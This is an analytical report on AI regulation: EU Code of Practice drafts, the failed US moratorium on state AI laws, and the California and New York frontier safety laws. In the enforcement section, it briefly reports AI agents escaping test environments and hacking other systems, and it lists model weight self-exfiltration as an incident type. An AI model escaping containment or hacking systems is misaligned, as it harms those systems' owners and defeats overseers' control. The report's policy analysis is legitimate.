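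The AI Office, the Commission unit that oversees these rules, chose the experts who drafted the code. Around 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The experts published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) in November and the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in December. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) followed in March, after 354 written submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues published the final safety rules, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), on 10 July, more than two months late.

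Three provisions changed as follows. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Version | Risks every signatory must assess | Outside evaluation before release | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; "large-scale discrimination" | "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" | Safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions |
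| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of human oversight; "large-scale, harmful manipulation"; "large-scale, illegal discrimination" | "relevant parts" of the risk assessment, if the developer can't show that the model adds no risk or lacks the expertise to assess it | "At a minimum", frameworks and model reports "or similar documents" |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Every identified systemic risk, unless the model is a safe derivative or "similarly safe as or safer than" one already on sale | The same documents, but only "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks" |
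| Final code, July 2025 | The same four, plus any others the developer identifies in a required search | Model evaluations, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator | Summaries, where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk; none for "similarly safe or safer" models |

### Fundamental rights and the list of risks

The largest cut to the mandatory list came in March 2025, when the drafters moved discrimination to an appendix of optional risks in the third draft. The appendix also covered privacy and other threats to fundamental rights. Privacy had never been on the mandatory list, but the second draft had committed signatories to consider it. Under the third draft, developers were to consider the optional risks where they could reasonably foresee them, and had to assess a risk further only if it was specific to the model's most advanced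 capabilities.

The third draft required developers to define an unacceptable level of risk only for the listed risks, so taking a risk off the list also removed it from this requirement. Outside assessors would examine only the risks that the developer had identified, so they had no duty to point out a missing one.

The drafters' reason was that other laws dealt with these harms better, including the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights group CDT, makes a good case that those laws were not enough. The Digital Services Act's risk assessments apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so they miss a company that only sells its model to other businesses. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems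 bind the company that builds the system, which may be unable to fix a bias in the underlying model.

The legal argument was more evenly balanced. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and the same sentence lists effects on fundamental rights. The drafters gave more weight to the first part of that sentence. Small, old models can be biased too, so bias doesn't obviously come from advanced capabilities. CDT replied with research on African American English, in which larger models processed the dialect better but could also become more biased against its speakers.

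Eight people who had negotiated the Act protested to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for it. They included Brando Benifei, the lead negotiator for Parliament, and Carme Artigas, the lead negotiator for the member states. They wrote that they had never meant addressing these risks to be voluntary, that a code could not narrow a law, and that Virkkunen should reject the code if necessary. Their account is good evidence of their intent, though a court would start from the text they agreed on. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to Virkkunen, objected that the draft had also downgraded the risks of child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent.

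The final code, by Samwald and colleagues, restored part of what the third draft had removed. Developers must assess four specified risks: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also list other risks that could be systemic, drawing on five broad types that include risks to fundamental rights, and decide which of them their model poses. So a developer has to consider large-scale discrimination, but may conclude that its model poses no such systemic risk. This is weaker than the first two drafts, which did not leave that decision to developers.

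Industry did not get everything it wanted from the list either. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register arguing the developers' case, asked the drafters to make harmful manipulation optional as well. It argued that manipulation depends mostly on how a product uses a model and that the Act already bans manipulative systems, but the drafters kept manipulation on the mandatory list. Cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control also stayed on that list throughout, so the code still covered the catastrophic risks that SB 1047 mainly addressed.

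### Outside evaluation

The think tank interface called mandatory external assessment before release arguably the most contentious measure in the code. The companies had a serious legal objection to it. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* pointed out that the Act itself did not provide for the external tests proposed in the code's first draft. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, allows internal or external testing as appropriate.

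In the second draft, the experts compromised and narrowed outside assessment to the cases in the table. They wrote that developers feared a "de facto pre-approval regime" and doubted that there were enough competent evaluators, while other participants wanted mandatory testing. A developer that searched in good faith and found no suitable assessor could use its own staff and explain why. It could also reject an assessor's conclusions if it recorded the disagreement in its report to the AI Office.

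The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* was tougher, although developers were still objecting. It required outside assessment of every identified systemic risk and set strict conditions for exempting "similarly safe" models. To qualify, a model could score no higher than the comparison model on tests of dangerous capabilities and could have no extra abilities. The developer also had to know a good deal about the comparison model's design and safeguards, so in practice the comparison model had to be one of its own or fully open.

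If a company's new model beats all its earlier models on a test of biological weapons knowledge, it would fail the first condition and need an outside assessment. A cheaper version of an existing model might well be exempt. This seems a sensible use of scarce evaluators, because they would assess the models people know least about.

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* argued that outside assessment should be entirely optional because the science was young and qualified assessors were few. The final code kept the requirement but narrowed it from the third draft's "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations" to model evaluations alone. Evaluations test what a model can do, while a full assessment also considers how likely the harm is and whether the safeguards are good enough. A developer that starts looking early and still finds no qualified evaluator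 can proceed without one, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Outside evaluators have no veto in any of the four versions, and the auditors in SB 1047's final text had none either. The EU requirement still gives the AI Office results that the developer did not produce alone.

### What developers must publish and report

The publication requirements were weakened the most. The first draft would have required developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each model, leaving out dangerous or commercially sensitive details. In the second draft, the experts let them instead publish a model card, the summary that companies often release with a new model. The experts wrote that developers had called the original duty too burdensome and said it went beyond what the Act requires.

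The third draft required publication only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The drafters said this was "to better align with the AI Act", but acknowledged in the same note that publishing such documents was already common practice in the industry. If so, the old duty would have placed little burden on most developers and would mainly have stopped them from abandoning the practice later, which is much of the purpose of a minimum safety standard.

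The final code calls for companies to publish summaries instead of the full documents. It also exempts "similarly safe or safer" models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A company may still publish more, but the public can no longer count on it. The August amendments to SB 1047, by contrast, had expanded what companies must publish.

The AI Office sees much more than the public does. The code requires developers to finish their framework at least two weeks before releasing a model and to give the office an unredacted copy within five business days. The first draft required developers to send a report on each model before they decided to release it. The drafters moved that deadline to the release itself in the second draft, again because companies feared a de facto approval system. The AI Office may therefore not learn of a problem until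 the day the model reaches customers.

Incident reporting rules became stricter over the same months. The second draft referred to "undue delay" but set no fixed deadlines. The third gave developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity incident, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. They had ten days for grave physical harm and fifteen for other serious harms. The drafters also required developers to keep incident records for 36 months instead of 12. The final code kept the tiered deadlines.

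The treatment of near misses was less consistent across drafts. The first draft required developers to report them, and the second only encouraged it. The third required developers to include known near misses only when reporting a similar serious incident. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* recommended removing this requirement because the Act covers only incidents that have happened. The final code still mentions near misses as part of incident reporting and requires developers to consider them when identifying risks.

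The drafters cut and later restored a requirement that developers check whether they are following their own frameworks. The second draft required this check six months after each release. The drafters removed it in March because developers complained about paperwork. The final code requires a yearly review in which a developer must list the times it broke its framework, explain why, and plan how to avoid doing so again. It did not restore the second draft's performance indicators, many of which had targets of 100 percent.

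The wording of the Act explains some of this pattern. Article 55 explicitly requires incident reports, so companies could dispute the details of that duty but not its existence. The article doesn't explicitly require companies to publish safety reports, and that duty shrank in every draft. Outside evaluation is a partial exception, because it survived even though the Act doesn't explicitly require it. Drafters could defend it more easily than publication, as part of the duty to use state-of-the-art evaluation methods.

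### Who influenced the text

The drafters' notes are the best evidence of industry influence. In several places the drafters name developers' objections and then describe the concession. They also record requests from other participants, including longer record-keeping for incidents, so the notes show that industry won often but not always in the negotiation.

*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, by Kroet, reported that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, used interviews and an analysis of lobbying papers to study access to the drafting process. They found that developers, including 15 American technology companies, were invited to dedicated workshops with the chairs, while civil society groups, publishers and small businesses took part in workshops mostly by voting for questions with emojis in an online tool. The two campaign groups concluded that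 technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules.

The finding on access is credible. A European Commission spokesperson told Kroet that all participants had the same opportunities "through the same channels", but in March the Commission had announced dedicated workshops for developers. It said then that the chairs also planned extra workshops for civil society and businesses that use the models.

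The access findings are not enough to support the conclusion about weakened rules. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying, which gave them a reason to read unequal access as undue influence. Some of the inequality has an innocent explanation, because only developers could tell the drafters whether a proposed test was practical. Industry also made up only about 20 percent of participants, according to CSIS, but a small group with private meetings can have more influence than a large one in a crowded online call. The study does identify a plausible route for the influence that the drafters' notes record.

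Access may have become more unequal towards the end. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (June 2025) wrote that a few leading American companies had seen the latest text when other participants had not. Paul Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati works at The Future Society, an AI governance group. Their article is an opinion piece arguing for a strong code. They thought the Commission judged success by whether big companies signed, which let each company use the threat of refusing as leverage. Meta had announced in February, five months before the final text, that it would not sign.

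The US government also opposed the code. Kroet reported that the Commission had confirmed receiving a letter from the American mission to the EU objecting to it. News of the letter came at the end of April 2025, after the third draft had already demoted fundamental rights and made publication conditional. American officials may have applied pressure earlier in private, but there is little sign that the letter changed the final text much, since that text kept outside evaluation and restored some attention to fundamental rights.

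### Did the drafts go beyond the Act?

The industry's case was stronger than its critics acknowledged. Legislators had voted for Article 55 but not for the drafters' additions. The companies argued that the code would be creating law if experts could turn a duty to assess risks into a duty to hire assessors and publish reports. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* gave some convincing examples. One measure required a detailed assessment four weeks after a developer notified the AI Office of a model, often before the model had finished training and could be tested. Another set qualifications, such as a PhD, for internal evaluation teams, without evidence that people with those qualifications ran better tests.

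CSIS supported the code but shared some of these concerns. Caroli objected to the second draft's proposal that developers make sure their business customers tested models as rigorously as the developers did, because the Act did not require this of those customers. She also warned that a code written against industry would lack legitimacy and that companies could refuse to sign. But the industry was divided on outside assessment, and she noted that Amodei agreed it should be mandatory.

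The code is voluntary and so can't add to the law, but it still puts pressure on companies that reject it. A developer that doesn't sign must demonstrate that its own methods are good enough, which Nemitz and Oueslati say takes extensive effort. But the Act requires state-of-the-art evaluation without describing it, so someone had to decide what the phrase means, and the companies would have benefited most if nobody had. The companies' argument was strongest on publication, where the Act gave the drafters little to work with, and weaker on testing.

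### Signatures and calls for delay

Most of the leading Western developers signed the code. The Commission's list of 1 August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest of the code, especially on copyright. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

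Refusing to sign the code doesn't exempt a company from Article 55. Meta has to show the AI Office by other means that it complies, and the Commission warned that companies outside the code might receive more requests for information. xAI's choice is more surprising, since it accepted the chapter with the heaviest safety duties. This suggests that the final safety rules were not prohibitively expensive to follow, though a company may also sign a commitment that it expects to meet with minimal effort.

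In early July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European businesses, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause before the Act's main obligations took effect, complaining that the rules were unclear and overlapping. The code was already late, and developers had only weeks to study it before their duties began. The Commission refused the pause, and Mistral signed the code soon afterwards.

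The Act gave companies some extra time by delaying enforcement. New models had to comply from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not use its enforcement powers until a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. During that year, the duties were legally binding, but compliance depended on companies' willingness to cooperate. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

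### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The calls for delay had more success with another part of the Act, the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply in August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's technology laws. The rules would apply no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and no later than August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission said the technical standards companies needed for compliance were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to make these the fixed dates.

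The proposal delayed rules for hiring software but did not change the core duties for general-purpose models, so news that the EU was "delaying the AI Act" was wrong about frontier models. The proposal also gave companies more time to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content from systems already on the market. It strengthened the AI Office by putting it, instead of national authorities, in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

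The code probably helped protect the frontier rules from delay. The case for postponing the high-risk rules was that companies had no finished standards to follow, but by November 2025 developers of general-purpose models had a code that most of the leading ones had signed. Those companies had also begun adapting their procedures to it. Patashnik's work on reforms suggests that such investments make a law harder to undo, although a few months of compliance is a small one for companies this rich.

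The delay also weakened the argument for moving risks to fundamental rights out of the code. The drafters had said other laws, including the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, would cover those risks. Those rules will now take effect more than a year later than the drafters expected.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, far more than SB 1047 would have allowed for a first violation involving a $100 million model.

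The European Commission can also fine a developer for failing to assess a risk properly, even if nobody has been hurt. California's SB 1047 lost most of its provisions for this kind of enforcement before it reached its final version. The EU's rules are therefore stronger on paper, but their effect depends on whether the Commission is willing to use these powers against companies it worked hard to persuade to sign the code.

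The rules may soon face an early test. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. According to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026), the Commission had asked both companies by mid-October how they contained and tested their models.

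Some lawyers quoted in that coverage argue that the Act doesn't cover this kind of testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. The exemption makes sense because developers have to be able to provoke dangerous behaviour in a laboratory to study it. A company that risked a fine whenever a test went badly might run fewer tests or disclose less about them.

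Other parts of the Act favour the Commission, though not decisively. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, which poorly describes an agent breaking out of a closed test. Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale, but the companies could argue that it applies only to models they have released or plan to release. They would find it harder to claim the exemption for an agent that ran on a model already on sale.

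Both companies signed the code, and Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. That is a useful standard for judging their conduct, but a voluntary code can't give the Commission powers that the Act withholds. If the lawyers are right, the gap would matter most for powerful models that a company uses only internally. Under the third draft, developers would only "consider notifying" the AI Office about such models, whereas SB 1047's final text would have covered them.

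## Congress tries to bar state AI laws, May to December 2025

In May 2025, Republicans in the US House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. They put the ban in President Trump's main tax and spending bill and offered no federal AI rules in exchange. The House passed the bill by one vote. Less than six weeks later, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. In November, House Republican leaders considered trying again through the annual defence bill, but they dropped the idea in early December.

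### What the ban covered

Section 43201 of the U.S. House's *HR 1* barred state and local governments from enforcing any law, existing or new, "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported nearly 100 state AI laws, with nearly 1,000 more pending.

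The definitions were broad. An "automated decision system" included any process that used statistical modelling or data analytics to produce a score or recommendation that materially influenced a human decision. A bank's credit-scoring formula would probably count, even if the bank did not consider it AI.

States could still enforce laws that helped companies deploy AI, as well as any provision that carried a criminal penalty. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, House Republicans added the exception for criminal penalties late, after talking to consumer protection groups, so that states could keep prosecuting people for child sexual abuse material. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said states would also be free to apply consumer protection laws that did not single out AI.

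The text supported him less than he suggested. It protected a law that met all three of its conditions: making AI easier to adopt, imposing no special requirements on AI, and charging only reasonable fees. Read literally, the first condition excludes an ordinary fraud statute, because nobody wrote it to promote AI. A court could have avoided that result by deciding that a general fraud law doesn't "regulate" AI, but a company facing a lawsuit would have had grounds to argue that the law was barred. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute made a similar point about privacy laws, telling The Markup (2025) that it was reasonable to read the exceptions as sparing them but risky to count on judges agreeing.

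A safety law for frontier models would have had no such defence. The ban covered documentation and performance requirements, such as the protocols, tests and audits in SB 1047. Under the criminal exception, a state could perhaps have kept a safety rule enforceable by making it a crime to break it, which is harsher than anything in SB 1047's final text.

### Why it was in a tax bill

Most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats. A budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, so a ban on state AI laws could pass in one without Democratic votes. But the Byrd Rule requires every provision in such a bill to relate directly to the budget. The Senate's parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether a provision complies, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes.

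The House bill tied the ban only loosely to the budget. It would have given the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems with AI, and it put the ban in the same section, but the ban would have applied to every state regardless of how the department spent the money. Inside Global Tech judged that the ban would probably have broken the Byrd Rule.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, released a different version on 5 June. He moved the $500 million to a $42.45 billion broadband grant programme known as BEAD, and made a pause in AI regulation a condition of receiving it. Formally, this turned a ban into an offer that a state could refuse. Split evenly among fifty states, $500 million is $10 million each. California, where most of the leading American developers are, would hardly have given up its AI laws for that.

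But the wording threatened much more than $10 million. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (2025), Arnold and Bullock concluded that a court would most likely apply the condition to the whole $42.45 billion. Their reading fits the version Cruz later took to the Senate floor, which let the Commerce Department take back "grant funds awarded" to a state that broke the condition, without limiting this to the new money (Congressional Record, 2025). An average state that accepted $10 million would have put about $850 million at risk. Arnold and Bullock also thought that AI companies could themselves have sued to block a state law, a power that has little to do with the terms of a broadband grant.

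The parliamentarian approved the provision around 22 June. By then, its backers had renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause". She reopened her review within days because senators disagreed about how much money was at stake. On 27 June she allowed it, provided the conditions applied only to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). Cruz declared the issue settled, but Arnold and Bullock found both problems still in the text three days later.

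### The case for a pause

Supporters mainly made the usual argument for preemption, that national businesses would otherwise face a patchwork of state rules. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio told Fortune (2025) that AI "doesn't understand state borders".

They also said the patchwork would hurt small firms most, and there is good reason to believe this. If checking a product against one state's AI law costs $200,000, checking it against ten costs $2 million. Microsoft would barely notice that expense, but it could use up a start-up's budget for the year. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025), a Center for American Progress report opposing the moratorium, accepts that these worries "may not be baseless" but argues that the largest companies would gain at least as much from a ban on state laws. That may be true, but it doesn't lower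 the start-up's costs. A better answer, at least for frontier safety rules, is that a law like SB 1047 exempts small developers.

Supporters of barring state AI laws argued that America's lead over China is narrow and that it can't afford to slow down. This argument is most persuasive against rules that could delay the training or release of a frontier model, but no state had such a rule in force in June 2025. It is weaker against other laws, such as a ban on cloning a singer's voice, which seems unlikely to help China.

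Obernolte blamed state legislatures for the failure of a federal privacy law the year before, saying that they felt "a creative ownership over their frameworks" and resisted a national replacement. If he is right, every new state AI law makes a federal one harder to pass. In Patashnik's account of durable reforms, the same process helps existing laws last, because they gain defenders.

Other supporters wanted more time. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called the moratorium a compromise that put getting regulation right ahead of getting it fast. In 2024, Anthropic had made a similar point about premature standards. But ten years is a long pause in this field, and the Center for American Progress pointed out that large language models had not existed ten years earlier.

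There was also little evidence in mid-2025 of a patchwork of conflicting state laws, because few of the laws had taken effect. Cruz's committee collected eleven supportive statements from business and conservative groups in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. Several mention conflicting state rules, but none names two laws that a company could not obey together. The costs were mostly predicted, though the prediction was reasonable given the number of pending bills.

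The ban's larger weakness was that it came with no federal standard. Sean Heather of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told a House hearing that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI on their own. But the EU limited its members' freedom by passing the AI Act, so the comparison supports a national law, not a ban on state laws with nothing to replace them. Supporters said a pause would give Congress room to write that law. It could as easily have removed the pressure to write one, since companies that already had the ban would have had little reason to ask for a federal law.

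### Who opposed it

The opposition included groups that rarely work together, from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. Most of them wanted to protect a particular kind of state law.

| Opponents | What they were defending |
| --- | --- |
| 17 Republican governors | AI laws their states had already passed, and the power to pass more |
| 40 state attorneys general | Their ability to enforce consumer protections against AI harms |
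| State legislators from all 50 states | Their ability to respond to new problems that voters brought to them |
| Child-safety groups and parents of children who died after online harms | State laws on social media and AI, and lawsuits already under way |
| Musicians and writers | Protection against AI copies, especially Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which covers artists' voices |
| Dockworkers' union | State laws to protect workers from automation |
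| Road-safety campaigners | State rules for self-driving cars |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards | State AI and child-safety laws in general |

The governors probably mattered most, because the votes in doubt were Republican. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led their letter of 27 June. The Republican governors (2025) praised the rest of the bill and objected to "one small portion of it", which let a Republican senator oppose the moratorium without opposing the president's main bill. They also complained that Congress was burying the provision without proper public debate.

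Hardly anyone in this coalition was mainly defending safety rules for frontier models, which had few organised defenders. In 2025 those rules depended on people who cared about children, singers and the powers of state government. The coalition was effective, but the frontier rules could have been given up in any deal that satisfied the other groups.

### The five-year deal and the 99–1 vote

The House passed the ban without a separate floor vote on it. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved its part of the bill 29–24 on 14 May, after rejecting a Democratic amendment to remove the ban. The Rules Committee then blocked another attempt to remove it, and the House passed the whole bill 215–214 on 22 May. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, wrote on X in June that she hadn't known the ban was in it and would have voted no. Had she done so, the bill would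 have failed that day, though party leaders would surely have revised it and tried again.

In the Senate, four Republicans could remove the pause if every Democrat joined them. By early June, Josh Hawley of Missouri was planning an amendment to do so, according to Roll Call (2025). Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, home to the country music industry, had objected in May that Congress should not block state laws before passing its own.

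Cruz therefore negotiated a compromise with Blackburn, which they announced on 29 June. It cut the pause to five years and listed general laws that states could keep enforcing, including those on deceptive practices, children's online safety, and the use of a person's voice or likeness. It also corrected the House's "and", so a general law no longer had to promote AI to qualify. But it protected these laws only where they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden", and it left out the House's exception for criminal penalties.

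Opponents attacked the burden clause within a day. In a statement that Senate Democrats published in *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a coalition of more than 130 organisations argued that many child-safety laws burden algorithms by design and so would lose their protection. Americans for Responsible Innovation said the same of the ELVIS Act, the law Blackburn most wanted to save. The coalition overstated its case by saying that states would have to prove their laws were not too burdensome, because the amendment doesn't say who has to prove what. But its main objection was sound, since a judge would have had to decide how much burden was too much, and a company could have raised that question about almost any law on the list.

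Blackburn abandoned the deal on the evening of 30 June. She said the provision could let big technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" and joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, in an amendment to strike it. Cruz told the Senate that the deal "would have passed easily" and that Trump had called it terrific. He blamed "outside interests" and said China and Gavin Newsom were among those who hated the deal. He then withdrew it. Because many colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter, he suggested that the Senate strike the provision by voice vote, which would have recorded no names.

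Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. Early on 1 July, 99 senators, including Cruz, voted to strike the provision. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced he would not seek re-election, voted to keep it.

The 99 senators who voted against the provision did not necessarily all oppose preemption. It was already lost by the time they voted, and supporting it would have annoyed governors and parents without saving it. The Center for American Progress, which welcomed the defeat, makes the same point, attributing the result to bad drafting and the convoluted changes needed to satisfy the Byrd Rule.

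The contest a day earlier was much closer. At least three Republicans (Blackburn, Hawley and Susan Collins of Maine) worked to remove the pause, one short of the number needed, and the compromise would have removed Blackburn from that group. Cruz had reason to exaggerate his support, but *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* also reported momentum behind the amended version. It might still have failed, because a successful Byrd Rule challenge to the flaws that Arnold and Bullock found would have left Cruz needing 60 votes. But if he had dropped the wording about burden, Blackburn might well have kept supporting the compromise. States that took the money would then have kept their child-safety and likeness laws but been unable to enforce frontier safety rules until 2030.

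The vote shows that once the deal had collapsed, almost no senator would publicly defend a ban on state laws without federal rules to replace them. Technology companies had lobbied hard for the measure, and Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called it the top priority of firms including Microsoft and Meta. A Microsoft spokesperson told GeekWire that the company had wanted a compromise, not a full moratorium. Much of the public argument against the ban was that Congress had passed no protections of its own. Blackburn made the same point on the Senate floor, listing federal bills on privacy and AI copies of people that had not passed while states acted.

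### The defence bill

On 17 November 2025, news broke that House Republican leaders were considering trying again to pass preemption, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this bill every year to set military policy, so sponsors of unrelated measures often try to attach them to it. Trump endorsed the idea the next day and called for a single federal standard.

The opposition quickly regrouped. On 25 November, a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a ban, according to NAAG (2025), their national association. JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) reported that they cited scams, "delusional" chatbot output that endangers mental health, and AI tools that have inappropriate conversations with children. House members who opposed the plan sent their own letter the next day.

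The defence bill also needed 60 votes in the Senate, not the simple majority that had made reconciliation attractive. Republicans held 53 seats, so they needed at least seven Democrats, and more if Blackburn or Hawley held out. Democrats had little reason to help without strong federal protections in exchange. Insisting on preemption would have endangered a bill that both parties wanted to pass.

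Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said in early December that Republicans would look for another place for the measure. The defence bill that Congress passed that month did not preempt state AI laws, and neither chamber held a separate vote on doing so. Trump instead signed an executive order on 11 December.

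## The frontier AI laws that states did pass, 2025 and 2026

While Congress argued about barring state AI laws, California, New York and Illinois passed safety rules for frontier developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. All three mainly require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. None includes the duty of reasonable care in SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

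### From the veto to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose how they manage risks and report serious incidents, and it stressed outside evaluation. It also described how tobacco companies had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer.

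Wiener's new bill, SB 53, set out to put the report into law. An analysis for a hearing on 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), calls it "much narrower than its predecessor". It also lists thirteen changes that legislators had made since the committee first approved the bill, "to address opposition concerns". Among other things, they:

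- dropped the outside audits that would have started in 2030
- raised the revenue at which a developer has the full duties from $100 million to $500 million
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- took away the Attorney General's power to update which developers the law covers
- removed contractors, including outside testers, from the whistleblower protections

Two of these changes are hard to reconcile with the report the bill was meant to implement. The experts had emphasised independent evaluation and called thresholds based on a company's size "generally undesirable" because a small company can build a dangerous model. They gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example.

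The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted that warning back to Wiener in a letter reprinted in the California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025). They opposed the bill unless he amended it. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. They also feared that hackers or foreign governments would steal the risk summaries that companies must send to the state. That worry is reasonable, since a summary of what a company's unreleased models can do would interest a foreign intelligence service. The law requires the state to restrict access to these summaries, but it doesn't give companies the 60-day correction period.

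Unions, child-safety groups, the University of California and Anthropic supported SB 53. Anthropic was the only frontier developer to register a position on either side. The law gave Anthropic several things it had asked for but not received in 2024, including 15 days to report incidents and no identity checks by cloud companies. The law is weaker in one respect than Anthropic's 2024 proposal, which included some liability for catastrophes.

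Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, described it as a blueprint for other states. He had faulted SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, but SB 53 also excludes smaller models. His signature suggests that SB 1047's duties troubled him more than its threshold did, though he may have minded the exclusion less in a law that is meant to provide less protection.

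### New York's rewrite

New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, in a version closer to SB 1047. Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025) explains that a developer had to write a safety protocol and put safeguards in place against unreasonable risks of critical harm. The developer also could not release a model if doing so would create such a risk. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that the act defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The penalty was up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

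The technology industry lobbied against the RAISE Act, and Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed to scale it back, according to Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. In a bargain common in New York, she signed the original bill and legislators agreed to amend it in the next session. She signed it in December 2025, within ten days of Trump's executive order on state AI laws.

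Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They repealed and replaced the original article, and much of the new text came from SB 53, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reported. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and the duty to install safeguards, and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent.

Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection was fair, because nobody knew how much risk a court would find unreasonable. But the amended law drops the duty instead of clarifying it, and California's law is no more specific about which precautions are good enough.

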